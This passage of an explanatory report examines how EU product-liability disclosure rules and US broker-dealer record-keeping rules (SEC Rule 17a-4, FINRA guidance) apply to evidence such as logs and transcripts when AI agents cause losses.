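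If the app firm fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The customer must also show that the defect caused her loss, but the court presumes this once the defect is established, if the loss is of a kind "typically consistent with the defect in question". It is unclear how this would work if the firm had withheld its logs, because nobody would have identified the defect. The firm may try to rebut either presumption, and the customer must still prove that she lost the photographs.

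### When another company has the evidence

The disclosure rule applies to the parties to the case, so if the customer sues only the app firm, she cannot use it to demand the storage company's log. The table shows how the European Union's rules might apply, depending on who has the evidence.

| Situation | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| The app firm has the transcript but withholds it | The court presumes a defect |
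| The storage company has the only useful log, and the customer has not sued it | Its refusal creates no presumption against the app firm |
| The customer sues both companies, and only the storage company withholds its log | The court presumes a defect, but the directive does not specify whether this also counts against the app firm |
| Every company has deleted its logs | There may be nothing to disclose, but the court can still presume a defect on other grounds |

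The directive does not define "at the defendant's disposal". If the app firm's contract lets it demand logs from the storage company, the customer could argue that those logs are at the app firm's disposal. Without such a contract, the app firm could truthfully say it has disclosed everything it has.

The customer can also sue the storage company and the model company as component makers. She would need a plausible case that a company's component was defective before that company had to disclose its evidence. The app firm's transcript might supply that case. If it contained a wrong list of duplicates from the storage server, she could use it to justify adding the storage company to the lawsuit, but the company may have deleted its log by then.

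When several companies are liable for the same damage, the customer can recover the full amount from any one of them. A company that has paid can seek a contribution from the others under national law. To do this, the app firm faces the same problem as the customer did, because it needs its suppliers' records to show whose component failed. It may also have given up its right to a contribution by contract if the supplier of a defective software component was a small company when it put the component on the market.

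### Claims that outlast the logs

The customer normally has three years to sue, starting when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she sued after two years, her claim would still be in time, but a model company that deletes requests after 30 days would have deleted its copy about 23 months earlier.

A firm might therefore be tempted to delete its logs quickly, because it can then argue that it has withheld nothing. How a court would treat deliberate deletion may depend on national law.

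Deleting logs early is still a risky defence. A court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would find them excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. Deleting 3,000 unique photographs during a search for duplicates might count as such a malfunction. Without a log, the app firm would struggle to rebut either presumption.

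Defendants also need records to defend themselves. The storage company would escape liability if it proved that the defect came from the app's design or the app firm's instructions. A signed copy of the list it returned would help show that the list was correct and that the host had shortened it.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a connected service under their control. For an agent whose model and tools keep changing, a dated version history may therefore be as useful as a record of the original product.

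The customer may have to disclose evidence too. If the agent runs on her own computer, as OpenClaw does, the best transcript may be on her disk. If the app firm shows why it needs the transcript, it can ask the court to order her to produce it. The transcript might show that she had approved the deletion, and a court may reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault. An attacker's part in the loss would not reduce the app firm's liability if the product was also defective.

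### What US broker-dealers have to keep

The SEC's rules avoid missing logs by specifying in advance what a firm must keep. The main rule, reproduced in FINRA's *SEA Rule 17a-4 and Related Interpretations* (2025), requires firms to keep core trading and account records for at least six years. They must keep communications about the firm's "business as such", along with any approvals, for at least three. Both kinds of record must be easy to access for the first two years.

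Some of the other required records are relevant to investigating an agent incident. Firms must keep evidence of any authority to trade on a customer's behalf, which could help show on whose authority an agent acted. They must also keep each version of their compliance manuals until three years after they stop using it, so an investigator can check which policy was in force on a given day. Few agent systems keep a similar history of their settings or tool descriptions.

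The rule also requires a firm that detects unauthorised access to customer information to keep written documentation for three years. The documentation must cover the incident, the firm's response, and its investigation of whether it had to notify anyone. This part of the rule does not expressly require the firm to keep the underlying logs. If an intruder used an agent to read customers' files, the firm could satisfy this part with a written account even if it lost the transcript.

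Firms that store records electronically must either use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase, or keep an audit trail of every change and deletion. The audit trail must show when each change happened and, where applicable, who made it, and it must allow the firm to recreate the original. Before the SEC amended the rule to add the audit trail option, these firms had to use unalterable storage.

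In the recruitment case, either method would have preserved the background-check vendor's original entry about the college.

Firms must also check automatically that their storage processes are complete and accurate. Like a hash chain, this check does not show that a record was true when it entered the system.

The rule also addresses a problem similar to that of rerunning an agent. Firms must keep their reports on unusual activity in customer accounts for 18 months, or be able to produce them again on request. If the firm has changed its computer system and can't reproduce a report in the original format, it must include a record of each change that affected the result. If it can't reproduce the report at all, it must produce the settings it originally used. An equivalent rule for agents would require a record of the model version, the standing instructions and the tool descriptions.

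### Records that an outside company stores

Rule 17a-4 is more useful for modular systems than the directive in one respect, because it requires commitments from outside companies that hold the records. Under the version that FINRA reproduces, an outside company that keeps required records for a broker-dealer must give the SEC a written undertaking. The company must acknowledge that the records belong to the broker-dealer and agree to surrender them promptly on request and let the SEC examine them. If the broker-dealer can reach the records without the company's help, a cloud company can give a weaker undertaking to assist the SEC as far as it can and not to obstruct access.

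The broker-dealer remains responsible in both cases, so it can't excuse a missing record by blaming its supplier. But the undertaking covers only records that the supplier keeps on the broker-dealer's behalf. A model company keeps its abuse log for its own purposes, so the rule probably doesn't apply to that log.

Suppose a brokerage's agent looks up a bond price through a data vendor's tool server and emails the price to a client. The price turns out to be wrong.

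| Record | Does Rule 17a-4 require the brokerage to keep it? |
|---|---|
| The email to the client | Yes, for at least three years |
| The result from the vendor's server | Unclear |
| The text that the model received and its reply | Unclear |
| The vendor's own log | Probably not |

The rule most clearly covers the record of what the client received. It is unclear whether the rule also covers the records needed to tell if the vendor supplied the wrong price or the model changed it.

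The industry wants to abolish the undertakings. SIFMA (2025), the trade association for US securities firms and asset managers, argued that they deter firms from adopting secure modern technology and reported that some cloud companies refuse to sign them. Those refusals show that a customer may have little influence over a large supplier, even when a regulator's rule supports its request. Without the undertakings, the broker-dealer would still have to produce its records, but the SEC would lose a direct promise from the company that stores them.

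### Whether a prompt is a record

The SEC has never defined "communications" or "business as such". Diamond and Sheridan's *AI Prompts and Responses* sets out the case for and against treating exchanges with an AI model as records under the rule. In a hypothetical example, a compliance officer uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure and keeps neither the prompts nor the replies. The procedure turns out to be flawed, and FINRA asks who wrote it.

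A firm could argue that it need not keep the exchange because communication takes place between people, and a prompt is more like a database search or an instruction to a spreadsheet. It could also argue that drafting a compliance procedure is not part of its business "as such", because it does not involve trading securities. A court recently rejected a similar argument from Arete Wealth Management, which had claimed that some of its text messages fell outside the rule.

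On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt could count as an indirect communication with the AI company's employees, who may review it. This argument seems weak because staff at some model companies can open customers' text only in limited circumstances, and a brokerage that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would have no such outside reader. Whether a prompt was a record would then depend on where the model ran.

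Diamond and Sheridan's argument from the rule's purpose is stronger. Like internal memoranda, prompts and replies can show how a firm reached a decision and how carefully it checked the result. They advise cautious firms to restrict staff to approved AI services that preserve prompts and replies.

Agents make it harder to decide what counts as a communication because many of their exchanges are between programs. A request to a price server looks even less like a communication between people than a prompt does, but it may be the best evidence of what went wrong. An agent's messages to clients are simpler, since FINRA holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them.

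### What FINRA suggests for agents

FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, warns that complicated multi-step reasoning can make an agent's results hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. Monitoring "may include" storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. An investigator could use these records to answer several questions, but the report does not require firms to keep them, set a retention period or mention the results that tools return.

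FINRA has also described the agents that its member firms are beginning to explore. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, lists agents that write software, look for fraud, monitor trading and carry out trades. Ruppert states that these observations create no new legal requirements.

FINRA's next oversight report, published on 7 December 2026, gives more specific suggestions. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) lists detailed activity logs, narrow access to systems and clear authority to shut an agent down among them. FINRA also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments and account changes, which would rule out the trading agents on Ruppert's list. A quarter of member firms have told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

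Existing rules apply in the meantime. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers took this view in July. A firm that sells compliance technology organised the panel, so its members had some interest in stressing the risks. But Duane Morris's *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), a law firm note, similarly describes regulators applying general rules that were written without AI in mind. It adds that FINRA has not begun formal rulemaking on AI but has told firms to expect more guidance and eventually rules.

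### The cost of keeping so much

Securities firms object that the current rules make them keep too much. SIFMA's *Data Supporting the Modernization of the Communications Retention Requirements* (2026) reports small, informal surveys of its industry. Large firms reported keeping 28 million communications on a typical weekday. Broker-dealers spent between $80,000 and about $37 million a year on storage, and firms used from three to more than 50 outside suppliers to capture messages.

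Uncertainty accounts for part of this volume. In the surveys, 44% of firms had not permanently deleted communications they had decided they did not need to keep. Firms worry more about being penalized for deleting too much than about the cost of storage. The figures come from an association campaigning for looser rules, but the fear is understandable given the penalties for failing to preserve messages on unapproved channels, which Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* puts at more than $1.1 billion since 2022.

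Keeping prompts would also create a privacy risk. FINRA warns that agents may unintentionally store or disclose sensitive data, and a complete log would hold another copy of that data for years. The EU directive limits this problem by restricting disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. It leaves data-protection law unchanged, so a possible lawsuit would not excuse a firm from its privacy duties.

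The SEC has largely accepted the complaint about cost. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, said some past record-keeping cases had used resources "not commensurate with any measure of investor harm", as ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported. The agency's 2026 agenda includes changes to the record rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers, which the agency labels deregulatory. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported in July that the agenda scheduled two proposals for October, one of which would clarify or remove the phrase "business as such".

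SIFMA wants firms to keep internal communications only if they pass between at least two people, one of whom has registered to work in the securities business. This would exclude automated messages and bot-generated content. Firms estimated that the change would remove 10% to 45% of their communications from record-keeping.

Many of those messages, such as routine system notices, may be worthless to an investigator. The exemption would also cover messages that agents exchange about a customer's order before one of them acts. The firm would still have to keep its record of the trade, but the messages that explained it could be lost.
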